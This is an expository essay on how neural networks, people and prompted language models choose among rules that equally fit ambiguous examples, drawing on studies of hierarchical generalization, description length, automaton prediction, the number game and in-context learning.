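Linguists have long studied a similar ambiguity in English questions. To turn "the newt does sing" into a question, a speaker moves "does" to the front. A learner could conclude that the first auxiliary verb moves, which is a rule about word order, or that the main clause's auxiliary moves, which is a rule about sentence structure. The two rules produce different questions from "the newt that doesn't swim does sing". The first-auxiliary rule gives "doesn't the newt that swim does sing?", and the main-auxiliary rule gives "does the newt that doesn't swim sing?"

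Children consistently follow the main-auxiliary rule. Noam Chomsky argued that they rarely hear sentences that distinguish the two rules, and so must have an innate preference for rules about structure. Other linguists dispute how rare such sentences are.

*Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020) tested whether neural networks also have this preference, which researchers call *hierarchical generalization*. The training questions fitted both rules. The networks were also trained to copy statements, some of which had a clause interrupting the subject, so this kind of sentence was not new to them at test time. McCoy and colleagues trained each architecture 100 times and checked the first word of the questions it produced.

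The table gives the median share of test questions that began with the main auxiliary. The rows are three kinds of recurrent network, which process a sentence word by word. The columns are versions of *attention*, which lets a network use information from earlier words. Unlike location-based attention, content-based attention selects positions in the sentence based on what is there.

| Network | No attention | Location-based | Content-based |
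|---|---|---|---|
| simple recurrent | did not learn the task | 43% | 64% |
| GRU | 1% | 78% | 17% |
| LSTM | 2% | 5% | 1% |

These design choices changed which rule the networks followed, even though they have no obvious connection to grammar. One difference is that a GRU keeps its internal values between −1 and 1, while part of an LSTM's memory has no such limit. That part can serve as a counter, which makes word positions easier to track. Limiting the LSTM's memory in the same way raised its score with location-based attention from 5% to 43%.

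A second task was to put past-tense sentences into the present, where a verb could agree with its subject (the structural rule) or with the nearest noun. All of these networks overwhelmingly made the verb agree with the nearest noun. Only a network whose computations followed each sentence's correct grammatical tree used the structural rule on both tasks, in 99% and 94% of cases. With incorrect trees, its scores fell to 5% and 7%.

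Lack of capacity does not explain these results. When McCoy and colleagues added training questions that fit only one of the rules, an ordinary GRU and the tree network each learned whichever rule those questions fit, and chose the right first word every time.

The main-auxiliary rule is probably shorter for a network that already has the tree than for one that must first work it out. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (DuSell and Cotterell, 2025) gave networks a *stack*, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first, which suits nested clauses. Some of these networks clearly preferred the main-auxiliary rule without receiving a tree. One version produced the whole question correctly 32% of the time on average, while earlier networks had typically scored 0%.

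### Comparing the probabilities of two grammars

McCoy and colleagues concluded that networks may need built-in grammatical structure to generalize as people do. That now seems too strong, because how a network generalizes also depends on what it has to predict. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) trained Transformers from scratch with five objectives. Only language modelling, in which the network predicts every word of the statement as well as the question, consistently led to the structural rule. Transformers trained this way followed the rule on English questions about 75% of the time, averaged over five runs. A GRU also switched to the main-auxiliary rule when trained as a language model.

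Their explanation is that a longer rule can be part of a shorter overall description. The rule "take the first auxiliary" looks simpler for choosing one word. But a language model has to account for whole sentences, and a grammar built from nested phrases may describe them more briefly.

Ahuja and colleagues tested this on verb agreement, because grammars for it were easier to write. In one grammar the verb agrees with its subject, and in the other with the nearest noun. Each generates 180 sentence types, which are sequences of word categories such as "determiner, singular noun, verb". The training data consisted of the 120 types that both grammars generate. The researchers also considered a list of the training types and a "one-state" grammar that lets any category follow any other. The prior gives lower probability to grammars with more symbols and rules. The table converts the researchers'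 log probabilities into bits, so the grammar with the lowest total is the most probable of these grammars. The last column repeats the calculation for smaller grammars and a training set with 12 types.

| Grammar | Grammar | Data, 120 types | Total | Total, 12 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| agree with subject | 529 | 922 | 1,451 | 293 |
| agree with nearest noun | 893 | 889 | 1,782 | 317 |
| list of types | 6,589 | 828 | 7,417 | 449 |
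| one-state | 84 | 3,314 | 3,398 | 248 |

With 120 types, the subject grammar has the lowest total, and Transformers made the main verb agree with its subject in nearly every test sentence. The subject grammar also beat the nearest-noun grammar on this set under all 49 versions of the prior that the researchers tried. With 12 types, the one-state grammar, which contains neither agreement rule, has the lowest total, and Transformers trained on those types chose the subject's form about half the time.

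The comparison is more sensitive to the choice to count each sentence type once, since the Transformers trained on 50,000 sentences. If all types are equally common, the nearest-noun grammar needs about 0.28 fewer bits per sentence than the subject grammar. This makes up for its extra 364 bits after about 1,300 sentences, by the crossover formula. At 50,000 sentences, the nearest-noun grammar has a lower total than the subject grammar, and the plain list has the lowest of all. So the Transformers did not learn the shortest of these descriptions of the sentences they saw. The account works only if repeated sentence types add little evidence for the learner, which may be true but needs its own support.

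A third rule, "agree with the first noun", could have produced the high score, because the main verb's subject is always the first noun in these test sentences. Ahuja and colleagues therefore checked every verb in each sentence. The first-noun rule gets all of them right only 33% of the time, and the Transformers did much better. On the tense task, however, some networks trained with another objective scored well but showed little sign of tree-like internal processing, so they may have used the first-noun rule.

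One trained network can contain both rules. Ahuja and colleagues took a partly trained model that used the main auxiliary in 30% of test questions and switched off some of its attention heads, the components that draw on earlier words. Switching off one set of heads raised that share to 100%, and switching off another lowered it to 0%. They could still find both sets late in training. When the training data included 10,000 questions that fitted only the main-auxiliary rule, they could no longer find a part of the network that followed the first-auxiliary rule.

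### Same data, different seed

The starting weights and the order of the examples can also determine which rule a model learns. In McCoy and colleagues' experiment, the scores of simple recurrent networks with content-based attention ranged from 17% to 90% across random seeds.

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained Transformer language models with 50 seeds for each set of training data. The sets had the same ambiguous questions and differed only in the statements that the models practised copying. When no copied statement had a clause between its subject and verb, none of the 50 models learned the main-auxiliary rule. When every copied statement had one, most models learned the rule. This fits Ahuja and colleagues' explanation, since such clauses make a nested grammar more useful.

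Mixtures gave less predictable results. Every model scored 100% on familiar kinds of sentence, but some kept switching between rules on the distinguishing questions during training. The runs that settled scored either 100% or 0% on those questions, and some mixtures produced both outcomes from the same data. Results also depended on how many sentence structures appeared among the copied statements. With fewer than 5, models memorized the structures and learned no general rule. With about 5 to 20, training was unstable, and with 50 or more, models reliably settled on one rule.

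A rule's length in a fixed description language doesn't change with the random seed, so length alone can't explain why two runs on the same data learn opposite rules. The two rules may have nearly equal total description lengths in these mixtures, in which case small differences at the start of training could determine which one a model learns. Qin and colleagues did not measure description lengths, so this is a guess.

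Evidence for a structural rule may also fail to carry over from one language to another. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on one language and then on English text that left the agreement rule ambiguous. For some models, the first-language text included evidence for the structural rule, and for others it did not. On English test pairs, where guessing gives 50%, this evidence raised accuracy from 52.8% to 54.5% when the first language was German, and from 51.2% to 51.8% when it was Japanese. When the first language was also English, the gain was 5.5 points, but it disappeared when the researchers gave the same words different code numbers in the two stages. The models seem to have learned a rule tied to particular words more than an abstract principle about sentences.

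### Description length as a training objective

If ordinary training already minimized description length, adding description length to the objective would change little. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) built or collected "golden" networks that match the true probabilities of six formal languages almost exactly. They then started searches from these networks under different *regularizers*, terms added to an objective to discourage overfitting.

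L1 regularization penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute sizes, and L2 the sum of their squares. Neither measures description length. The weight 0.02234 is smaller than 0.1, but as a fraction it is 1117/50,000, which takes more bits to write than 1/10. The MDL objective adds up the bits needed to encode these fractions, the network's units and connections, and the training data given the network. Gradient descent can't minimize this sum because the length of a fraction doesn't change smoothly with its value. Abudy and colleagues therefore used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps the ones that score better.

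The table shows the network's size before and after the MDL search, and how many more bits than the theoretical minimum each search's final network needed for test strings.

| Language | Golden network, bits | After MDL, bits | Excess: MDL | L1 | L2 | No regularizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a's, then equally many b's | 139 | 139 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 13.0% |
| a's, b's and c's in equal runs | 241 | 241 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
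| one kind of bracket | 113 | 113 | 0.1% | 7.5% | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| two kinds of bracket | 579 | 327 | 2.0% | 16.1% | 21.3% | 12.5% |
| addition formulas | 967 | 431 | −0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 7.0% |
| toy English | 870 | 414 | 2.0% | 12.6% | 21.0% | 39.4% |

(The negative figure is possible because the test set is finite.)

On the first language, the search without a regularizer found a network that needed 44 fewer bits for the training strings but was 291 bits longer. It had fitted accidental features of the sample, and the MDL objective scores it worse because it adds the two lengths. MDL did not always preserve an exact solution. In toy English, it more than halved the network's length, but the shorter network gave zero probability to some correct next words. When the researchers allowed only the weights to change, MDL still did best or tied for best on nearly every language, but on the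 first three languages all the methods were within 1.3% of the minimum.

The evidence about ordinary training comes from a smaller experiment that started gradient descent from golden networks for three of the languages. Without a regularizer, the encoded weights for the first language grew from 274 to 5,524 bits, but the excess on test strings rose only from 0.1% to 0.2%. L1 and L2 regularization also lengthened the encoded weights and raised the excess more, to as much as 5.0%. So gradient descent does not minimize the length of a network's weights under this encoding.

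Gradient descent could still favour simple functions. If a weight moves from 1/2 to 0.50013, the fraction that encodes it becomes much longer, but the network computes almost the same function. The unregularized networks seem to have changed mostly in this way. Code lengths based on a network's predictions, such as prequential code length, would hardly change, so this result doesn't conflict with Marty and colleagues' success in predicting when classifiers change features. The larger failures without a regularizer came from the genetic search, which may overfit in ways that gradient descent does not.

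Abudy and colleagues say that MDL selects correct solutions regardless of the optimization method, but they never combined it with gradient descent. They also started from correct networks, so their results don't show whether a search could find those networks unaided. They did not test a task like question formation, where the choice of code could determine which of two rules scores better under MDL.

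## How people extend sequences and choose among rules

If people represent rules in a mental language, psychologists can't inspect that language to measure directly which rule is shortest for a given person. They can instead give people examples that fit several rules, use each person's predictions to infer which rule that person follows, and check which measure of complexity best accounts for the choices.

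Kendall and Oprea (2024), in *On the complexity of forming mental models*, did this with *finite automata*, machines that are always in one of a few states. Each state has an output, and the current state and the input together determine the next state. One of their automata has two states, with outputs x and y, and starts in the x state. Input a keeps it in the same state, and input b moves it to the other one. The inputs b, a, b, b therefore give the outputs y, y, x, y.

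Each participant did eight tasks, one for each of eight automata with two or three states. They watched 12 inputs appear, each followed by an output, and then predicted the outputs for 12 more inputs without feedback. They could earn 35 cents for each correct prediction. Finally, they described the rule in words for a future participant who would not see the examples.

The 99 people in the "Unique" treatment saw examples that fit only one automaton with fewer than four states. The 101 people in the "Multiple" treatment saw examples that fit between 2 and 20 such automata. These automaton counts exclude trivial machines, such as those that get stuck in one state. Larger machines always fit the examples too, but hardly anyone described one that did. Kendall and Oprea counted a participant as having found a rule if at least 11 of their 12 predictions agreed with an automaton that fit the examples.

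One of the data sets that Kendall and Oprea (2024) list in *Supplement to "On the complexity of forming mental models"* shows how the Multiple treatment worked. The first output was x, and the 12 inputs and the outputs that followed them were:

| Input | b | a | b | a | b | b | b | b | b | b | b | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | y | x | y | x | y | y | y | y | y | y | y | x |

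A copying rule, in which a gives x and b gives y, fits the examples. So does a switching rule, in which b gives y and a gives the opposite of the previous output. The two rules agree on these examples because every a comes straight after a y. The 13th input, the first that people had to predict, was another a. The copying rule gives x for it and the switching rule gives y, so this input distinguished the two rules. In this task, 84% of people found a rule that fit, and 69% found the copying rule, although 20 small automata were available.

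### What made a rule simple

Across the Multiple tasks, a statistical model of people's predictions clearly identified one rule in 58% of cases. People chose the simplest available rule in more than two-thirds of those cases, compared with less than a third expected from random choice.

This result uses the two measures of simplicity that worked best. *Partition complexity* is the number of patterns someone has to tell apart to predict the next output. *Sparsity complexity* is the number of earlier inputs and outputs they have to check. The copying rule has two patterns (a gives x, b gives y) and requires checking one item, the latest input. The switching rule has three patterns, because the effect of an a depends on the previous output, and requires checking two items.

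Other measures can rank the same rules differently. Both automata have two states, but the switching rule is simpler if we count the arrows between states in their diagrams, because it has three and the other has four.

The table shows how often people in the Unique treatment found each rule and how often they could describe it.

| Rule | States | Patterns | Items to check | Found | Described |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
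| x and y alternate | 2 | 2 | 1 | 76% | 69% |
| x, y, x repeats | 3 | 2 | 1 | 73% | 56% |
| a gives x, b gives y | 2 | 2 | 1 | 64% | 56% |
| a gives x, b changes the output | 2 | 3 | 2 | 35% | 20% |
| a gives x, a run of b's gives x, y, x, x, y, x and so on | 3 | 5 | 4 | 29% | 8% |
| y if the last two inputs were b, otherwise x | 3 | 3 | 2 | 22% | 15% |
| b changes the output, a keeps it | 2 | 4 | 2 | 22% | 19% |
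| each b moves one step along y, x, x, while a keeps the output | 3 | unlimited | unlimited | 5% | 2% |

The last rule has no finite list of patterns because any number of a's can come between two b's, so no fixed number of recent items is always enough.

Kendall and Oprea compared 14 measures with these success rates. Partition complexity and sparsity complexity each had a rank correlation with success rates of two-thirds or more. The number of states was a poor predictor, as the table suggests, since 73% of people found a three-state rule that ignores the inputs, while only 22% found the two-state rule in which b changes the output.

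Approximations to Kolmogorov complexity also did poorly, with correlations below 0.5. These included the Lempel-Ziv score, which researchers also use to measure the complexity of random networks. The fifth rule in the table produces mostly x's, so its outputs compress at least as well as those of the rule that repeats x, y, x, but people found the repeating rule two and a half times as often.

This is weaker evidence against description length than it might seem, because the scores measured how well the inputs or the outputs compress on their own. The length of a rule is closer to the length of a program that turns the inputs into the outputs. Kendall and Oprea agree that the length of such a program would be a more promising measure, but they knew of no way to approximate it. They also left the string measures out of their analysis of the Multiple treatment, so the experiment doesn't show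 how well Kolmogorov complexity predicts which rule people choose when several fit the data.

Partition complexity is a kind of description length, because it counts the lines in a list of instructions such as "if the input is a, answer x". So the results could mean that people prefer short rules, if length is measured by the number of cases a rule lists. With 14 measures compared on only eight rules, one could easily do well by luck. But the same two measures also came first in the Multiple treatment, which involved different people and a different question.

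The experiment can't separate a preference for simple rules from a greater chance of thinking of them. Someone who never thinks of the switching rule has not rejected it. Having several rules that fit raised the share of people who found one from 41% to about 51%, but the number of fitting rules did not predict the size of the increase. Kendall and Oprea conclude that people search in a directed way, and that they are either attracted to simple rules or good at discovering them. Neural networks raise a similar problem, because a rule that a network learns quickly can remove the pressure to learn another.

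Asking people which rule they used would not have reliably identified it, because they described a correct rule only 65% as often as they used one. One participant told a future participant, "I'm sorry, you're on your own with this one," despite having successfully predicted the fifth rule's outputs.

### Languages of thought

Long before this experiment, psychologists had proposed mental languages that could do more than list cases. According to the *language of thought* hypothesis, people represent patterns as expressions built from a small stock of operations, somewhat like programs. In an early example, Simon and Kotovsky described letter series such as "cadaeafa" with operations such as "same letter" and "next letter". If the hypothesis is right, a pattern should be simple for a person when its shortest expression in the mental language is short.

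Planton, van Kerkoerle and colleagues (2021) tested a language for describing sequences of two sounds, A and B, in *A theory of memory for binary sequences*. It has operations for staying on the same sound, switching to the other one and repeating an expression, including one that already contains repeats. In this language AAABBBAAABBB is no more complex than AAABBB, because both consist of a run of three followed by a switch and differ only in how many times this is repeated.

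Participants heard a sequence repeatedly and tried to detect occasional wrong tones. For ten sequences of 16 tones, the length of the shortest expression correlated at 0.98 with a score that combined errors and reaction times. For sequences of 12 tones, the correlation was 0.63. For sequences of six tones, expression length had no detectable effect once the researchers accounted for how surprising the wrong tone was, given the tone before it.

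People therefore seem to compress a sequence mainly when it is too long to remember item by item. Ambiguous sequences are often much shorter, such as 7, 11, 15. The task also tested memory for a sequence that participants had already heard in full, so they never had to choose between continuations.

Mills, Tenenbaum and Cheyette (2023), in *Human spatiotemporal pattern learning as probabilistic program synthesis*, asked 50 people to watch a dot move around a screen and click where they expected it to go next. The 50 paths included spirals, zigzags, polygons and staircases. On average, people's first click was correct for 12 of the 20 moves in a path.

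A Bayesian model that inferred short programs built from operations such as "move", "turn" and "repeat" fit the clicks best. A square, for instance, is "move, then turn 90 degrees" repeated four times. The model fit much better than regression and two other statistical models. One describes each of the dot's coordinates with a single type of curve, such as a smooth or a periodic one, and the other can combine several types. In a preliminary test, an LSTM network trained on thousands of paths from the program model learned those paths fairly well but generalized poorly to those in the experiment.

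When the path was ambiguous, different people seemed to follow different definite rules. In one case, the dots so far formed a right angle, and the next clicks formed three clusters. One cluster continued straight ahead, and the other two turned in different directions. If each person had averaged over the possible rules, more clicks should have landed between the clusters.

The program model did not match people perfectly. The difficulty of a path for the model had a correlation of only 0.56 with its difficulty for people. Early in a path, the model was also more likely than people to choose a very simple program that fit the data badly, so its preference for short programs may have been too strong.

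### Limits on what people can work out

A preference for short rules doesn't always decide between two rules, because they can be equally short. In *Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity Based on Cognitive Models*, Strannegård, Nizamani and colleagues (2013) give the sequence 4, 7, 12, 20, which fits two rules. "Add the previous two numbers and then add 1" gives 33 as the next number, while "Multiply the difference between the previous two numbers by 4" gives 32. Both rules are five symbols long in the paper's language, which counts a reference to an earlier number as one symbol.

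Their program looks for the shortest rule that fits a number series. It discards any rule whose calculations require it to hold more than eight symbols at once, a limit that represents a person's working memory. If two rules are equally short, it uses further preferences to choose between them, and in this case it picks the smaller answer, 32.

The memory limit would also rule out one of the continuations of 7, 11, 15. In this language the linear rule can be written as "add 4 to the previous number", which takes three symbols. The language has no OR, so the rival rule has to be written arithmetically as 3 × n ÷ 4 × 4 + 3, which takes nine. A simplicity prior would make that version of the rule improbable, though enough evidence could still make it probable, whereas a strict memory limit excludes it regardless of the evidence.

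The program solved 28 of the 38 number series in an intelligence test, more than the average person solves. Three mathematical software packages each solved between 9 and 12. Lowering the limit from eight symbols to seven reduced the program's score, while raising it to nine made no difference. The study did not test people, and the test accepts only one answer to each series, so the score mainly shows that short, easily calculated rules match what the test's writers intended.

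People also miss some regularities that a short program can produce. In *From Algorithmic to Subjective Randomness*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2003) point out that a few lines of code can generate "random" numbers that people could hardly tell from coin flips. They argue that Kolmogorov complexity is too permissive as a model of people because it counts every such regularity.

The patterns people notice depend on how they see the data. Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked 40 students to judge whether sequences of eight heads and tails came from a fair coin or from a more regular process. Half saw each whole sequence at once, and half saw one item at a time. A model of the first group's answers had to include mirror symmetry as well as exact repetition. For the second group, including symmetry did not significantly improve the model. This makes sense if people store items in order, because checking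 for symmetry requires reading the sequence backwards. So the same sequence can be simpler for a person who sees it all at once than for one who sees it item by item.

### Counting repeats instead of finding the shortest rule

Finding the shortest description of a sequence can require searching through a huge number of candidates. Rubino, Dayan and Wu (2026), in *Simplicity guides the discovery and use of compositionality*, tested whether people instead use something easier to calculate. Participants moved through a grid by choosing left, right or up at each step. The one correct path was hidden, and they lost a "life" for each wrong move.

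In the first two experiments, each path was a sequence of two kinds of block, A and B. Each block was a fixed series of four moves, such as left, left, up, up. After A, A, B, A, B, for example, a participant had to guess whether the next block was A or B.

The researchers' new measure, *fragment simplicity*, counts the stretches of a sequence, of any length, that contain a repetition or a symmetry. Adding A to the sequence above gives a score of 7, while adding B gives 6. People tended to choose the block that gave the higher score. The measure also predicted their accuracy better than several other measures, including a standard compression method and the length of the shortest expression in the language Planton and colleagues had used.

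The bias appeared in all three experiments:

- In the first, 66 people knew about the blocks. A limit of 20 seconds per maze reduced their accuracy from 74% to 69%, but it did not weaken their preference for simpler arrangements.
- In the second, nobody told the 59 participants that the blocks existed. They were about as accurate as the first group and had a similar preference.
- In the third, 58 people followed paths without any blocks, in which each move was about as likely to follow another as before. They still preferred moves that made the path simpler, though less strongly, and this neither helped nor hurt their accuracy.

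The third experiment is the most informative about inductive bias, because the mazes gave people no reason to expect simple paths. People must have brought at least part of their preference for simple paths to the task. This preference also made their choices faster, so they may use it to guess quickly.

Counting repeats explains most of what the shortest expression explains in these results, and it requires no search through possible programs. The results don't rule out that people sometimes look for the shortest rule, because a sequence full of repeats usually has a short description too, and the shortest-expression measure came second overall in the first experiment.

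### Earlier rules make later ones shorter

Zhou, Nagy and colleagues (2026), in *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning*, propose that people store useful programs in a mental library and can reuse them to describe later patterns more briefly. In a fixed mental language, a pattern's description would have the same length whatever the person had learned before.

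Knowing other melodies can change which rule a learner favours for a new one. Suppose two rules fit the new melody and take 24 and 30 bits to write out (all lengths here are invented). If a rule's prior probability halves with each extra bit, the prior favours the first rule by 64 to 1. Now suppose the second rule contains a 20-bit pattern that the learner knows from another melody and can refer to in 4 bits. The second rule then takes only 14 bits, and the prior favours it by 1,024 to 1.

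In their model, a learner tries to minimize

errors + β × program length

This resembles the two-part sum in minimum description length, except that β sets the weight given to length. With a high β, the learner accepts some wrong notes to get a shorter program. The model also limits how many candidate programs the learner can consider and how far back it can revise its guesses.

Ninety-six people learned parts of five melodies, recalled them and then predicted how each one continued. They got 46% of the notes wrong in recall, compared with 83% for random answers. They often recalled a simpler pattern than the original. This error was about five times as common as the next most common one, repeating earlier material.

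The model that fit best had one library for patterns within a melody and another for patterns shared between melodies. It was the best of five models for 53 of the 96 people, and on average it also predicted their continuations best. It was much worse at predicting individual differences. Its predicted error rates in the continuation task had a correlation of only 0.23 with people's actual error rates.

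Most of this evidence for a growing library comes from comparing models. The second maze experiment is a more direct test because its participants saw the mazes in random orders. Rubino and colleagues report that those who happened to get simpler arrangements of blocks in the first half showed a stronger preference for simple arrangements in the second. So the rule that seems natural to a person can depend on the examples they saw first, just as the rule a network learns can depend on its pretraining.

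### The number game

In the *number game*, people see a few numbers between 1 and 100 that belong to an unknown concept, and judge which other numbers belong to it. Joshua Tenenbaum introduced the game in the late 1990s to study when people generalize by rule and when by similarity. When people saw only 60, they rated many numbers that resembled it in some way as moderately likely to belong. When they saw 60, 80, 10 and 30, they accepted the multiples of ten and rejected almost everything else.

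Bayes' rule can produce both kinds of behaviour. Suppose a learner considers three concepts, gives them equal priors and assumes the examples are random draws from the right one. A concept with n members then gives each member a probability of 1/n.

| Concept | Members | Posterior after 60 | Posterior after 60, 80, 10, 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| multiples of ten | 10 | 59.7% | 99.8% |
| 50 to 70 | 21 | 28.4% | 0% |
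| even numbers | 50 | 11.9% | 0.2% |

The probability that another number belongs is the sum of the posteriors of the concepts that contain it. After the first example, this probability is 72% for 80, 40% for 62 and 28% for 55. These graded answers look like judgements of similarity, although the learner uses only rules. After four examples, the probability is 100% for 80 and 0.2% for 62, so the learner now appears to follow a single rule.

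The four examples fit both "even numbers" and "multiples of ten", and the two concepts are about equally easy to describe. The learner prefers the smaller concept because four multiples of ten would be a remarkable coincidence if any even number could have come up. This preference comes from the likelihood, so it is separate from any preference for simple rules. It disappears when someone picks the example inputs without regard to the rule, as in the automaton experiment.

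People depart from this calculation in one important way. The product of the likelihoods doesn't depend on the order of the examples, but people's answers do. Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, describe an experiment by Thaker and colleagues that used the same seven numbers in two orders:

| Order | What people tended to infer |
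|---|---|
| 30, 31, 33, 24, 21, 36, 39 | numbers around 30 |
| 30, 33, 24, 21, 36, 31, 39 | multiples of three, with 31 ignored |

In the first order, people kept their early guess even though four multiples of three followed. In the second, they had already settled on multiples of three when they saw 31. Remembering three unrelated numbers during the task made people stick to their early guesses even more.

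A likely explanation is that people keep only a few candidate rules in mind and revise those, so a rule they dropped early may not return. Piriyakulkij and colleagues reproduced the order effects with a model that tracks 70 candidates and uses a language model to propose new ones. When they reduced the number of candidates to 20, the model reproduced the effect of the distraction.

The same approach worked on a set of 250 rules for transforming lists of numbers. With only five proposals at a time, it predicted which rules people would find hard much more accurately than an earlier system that searched up to 500,000 programs. So people's choices may depend heavily on which rules come to mind, as well as on how they rank those rules.

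### When people prefer the more complex rule

Some studies find the opposite preference. Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2017), in *Opponent Uses of Simplicity and Complexity in Causal Explanation*, summarize earlier experiments in which people chose a curve to describe a scatter of points. People tended to choose curves that were more complex than was best for prediction. They also judged complex curves to be closer to the points than simpler curves when the actual distance was the same.

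In *Humans neglect complexity in predictive model selection*, participants chose between predictive models and saw the data behind each one. They often preferred a model that *overfit*, meaning it matched accidental features of the data and so predicted new cases less well. With little data and a lot of noise, a model that is too simple to be correct can still make the best predictions, but participants only partly allowed for this.

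Johnson and colleagues suggest that people treat simplicity as a sign that an explanation has a high prior probability, and complexity as a sign that it fits the data well. They asked people about imaginary patients with two symptoms, which could be explained by one disease that causes both or by two diseases that each cause one. People thought that patients with the one disease were more common, but that a patient with the two diseases was more likely to develop both symptoms.

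If that is right, people should find complexity less appealing when there is no doubt about the fit. A second experiment with 66 people varied how reliably the diseases caused their symptoms, while keeping the two explanations about equally good at predicting those symptoms. Ratings ran from −5 (strong preference for one disease) to +5 (strong preference for two).

| How often each of the two diseases caused its symptom | Average rating |
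|---|---|
| 100% | −3.81 |
| 90% | −3.00 |
| 80% | −2.50 |
| 70% | −2.48 |

Uncertainty weakened the preference for the simple explanation but did not reverse it. Something else must also have affected the results of the curve experiments.

One possible explanation is that a complex curve usually does fit noisy points better. In the automaton experiment, every fitting rule matched the examples exactly, so the underdetermination was strict. A scatter of points is closer to near underdetermination, where a learner has to weigh a rule's length against its fit. The weight β from the melody model shows how one weak preference for simplicity could produce both results. Suppose a complex rule is 30 bits longer than a simple one. If both fit perfectly, a person with any β above zero would choose the simple rule. If the complex rule needs 12 fewer bits to encode the errors, the person would choose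 the simple rule only if β is above 0.4. A person with a β of 0.2 would therefore choose the simple automaton every time but also choose the curve that overfits, whereas minimum description length sets β at 1.

An experiment by Tania Lombrozo, cited by Johnson and colleagues, suggests roughly how strong the preference is. When the fit was equal, people chose two diseases over one only if the two together were at least four times as likely beforehand. A factor of four is two bits, so even a modest difference in fit could outweigh it. However, this explanation does not account for why people see a complex curve as fitting the data more closely when it doesn't.

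The tasks also differ in how much people must do themselves. A person who predicts an automaton's outputs must find a rule and then apply it 12 times, and both steps are easier with a simple rule. A person who picks a curve or a forecasting model is given the options, and a computer can do the calculations. This difference could explain why complexity deters people so little in those choices. But people in the disease experiments were also given the explanations, and they still preferred the simple one. To test whether people favor a simple rule because it is easier to find and use, researchers could show them the copying and switching rules side by side and ask which one they expect to hold for the next input. If the preference for copying disappeared, the difficulty of finding or using the switching rule would be the more likely cause.

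## Language models given ambiguous examples in a prompt

Inferring a rule from examples in a prompt is called *in-context learning*. The language model's weights stay fixed, so when two rules fit the examples, its choice depends on which one pretraining and later training, such as training to follow instructions, made more likely. In Bayesian terms, training supplies the prior and the prompt supplies the data.

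### Does the stated rule match the next number?

Bartsch and colleagues tested three OpenAI models that were current in 2023 on 57 ambiguous integer sequences. They asked for the next number in one prompt and for the rule, as a line of Python code, in another. Both prompts listed the possible functions and included eight worked examples. A model's two answers counted as consistent if its rule produced both the original sequence and the next number it had given.

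GPT-4 gave consistent answers 82% of the time, GPT-3.5 75% and text-davinci-003 67%. The researchers would have expected between 8.5% and 15% if the models had picked randomly among valid answers. Telling the models to choose randomly when several functions fitted made little difference.

This agreement partly reflects the method, which always took each model's most likely answer. Probabilities were available only for text-davinci-003. When predicting the next number, that model almost always ranked the other valid continuations above every invalid one, so it had not settled on a single rule. When it had to pick a rule from a list, it ranked the other valid rules above every invalid one in at most 30% of cases.

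The test measures whether the rule a model outputs matches its next number, regardless of how simple the rule is. For the sequence 7, 11, 15, a model that outputs the OR rule and continues with 15 is as consistent as one that outputs the linear rule and continues with 19. Even GPT-4's rule and next number disagreed 18% of the time, which suggests some caution about the rules that models output.

### Text with two usable features

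Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, tested which rule a model uses when two fit its examples. They prompted two versions of GPT-3 with sixteen texts labelled 0 or 1, in which two features predicted the label equally well. For example, every text labelled 1 might be a positive film review and every text labelled 0 a negative restaurant review. They then tested the models on texts where the features disagreed, such as positive restaurant reviews.

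Both versions strongly preferred sentiment to the alternatives, which included the type of review, its length and whether it ended with an exclamation mark. The sentiment rule is much longer than the exclamation mark rule when written in an ordinary programming language, because judging sentiment takes a large vocabulary and some grammar, while a program can check the last character in one line.

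The two versions differed on tasks with pairs of sentences, such as deciding whether the first sentence implies the second. The base model, davinci, tended to use other features, such as whether the text came from a government document or from fiction. The version trained to follow instructions, text-davinci-002, tended to use whether the first sentence implied the second. Si and colleagues suggest that its extra training may have included similar tasks.

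They also tried to make the models use the other feature. The table shows how often text-davinci-002 did so on the implication task.

| Other feature | Ambiguous examples only | Labels that name the feature | Instruction to use it | Eight examples that contradict implication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| government or fiction | 28.7% | 95.5% | 70.7% | 66.0% |
| government or telephone | 39.5% | 97.7% | 80.8% | 85.4% |
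| length of the second sentence | 27.3% | 22.8% | 34.1% | 40.1% |
| "not", "n't" or "no" in the second sentence | 34.7% | 33.8% | 63.4% | 35.4% |
| shared words | 39.2% | 36.0% | 35.4% | 51.9% |

In the last column, the other feature predicts all sixteen labels correctly, and the implication rule predicts only eight. A Bayesian who allowed for occasional errors would need an extremely strong prior to keep favoring the implication rule. Yet the model followed sentence length only 40.1% of the time. Replacing 0 and 1 with words like "government" and "fiction" worked better than the counterexamples, but only for features related to the text's subject.

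Counterexamples can still help. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compared prompts whose examples fitted several plausible rules with prompts whose examples pointed more clearly to one. Models were more accurate with the clearer prompts on both of the paper's tasks, and the gap generally widened as the number of examples rose from two to eight.

### The size principle

In the number game, randomly drawn examples favour the smaller of two concepts that contain them, which is called the *size principle*. It can make a longer rule the better choice even when a shorter one fits every example. Suppose a program produces 93, 43, 83 and 53, which fit both "odd numbers" and "numbers ending in 3". There are 50 odd numbers up to 100 but only ten that end in 3, so each example multiplies the odds in favour of the narrower rule by 5.

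If the broader rule has N members, the narrower one has n members and a description that is d bits longer, and the learner has seen k examples, then

odds of narrower to broader = 2^−d × (N/n)^k

Suppose "ends in 3" takes 5 bits more than "odd".

| Examples seen | Odds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 32 to 1 for "odd" |
| 1 | 6.4 to 1 for "odd" |
| 2 | 1.3 to 1 for "odd" |
| 3 | 3.9 to 1 for "ends in 3" |
| 4 | 19.5 to 1 for "ends in 3" |

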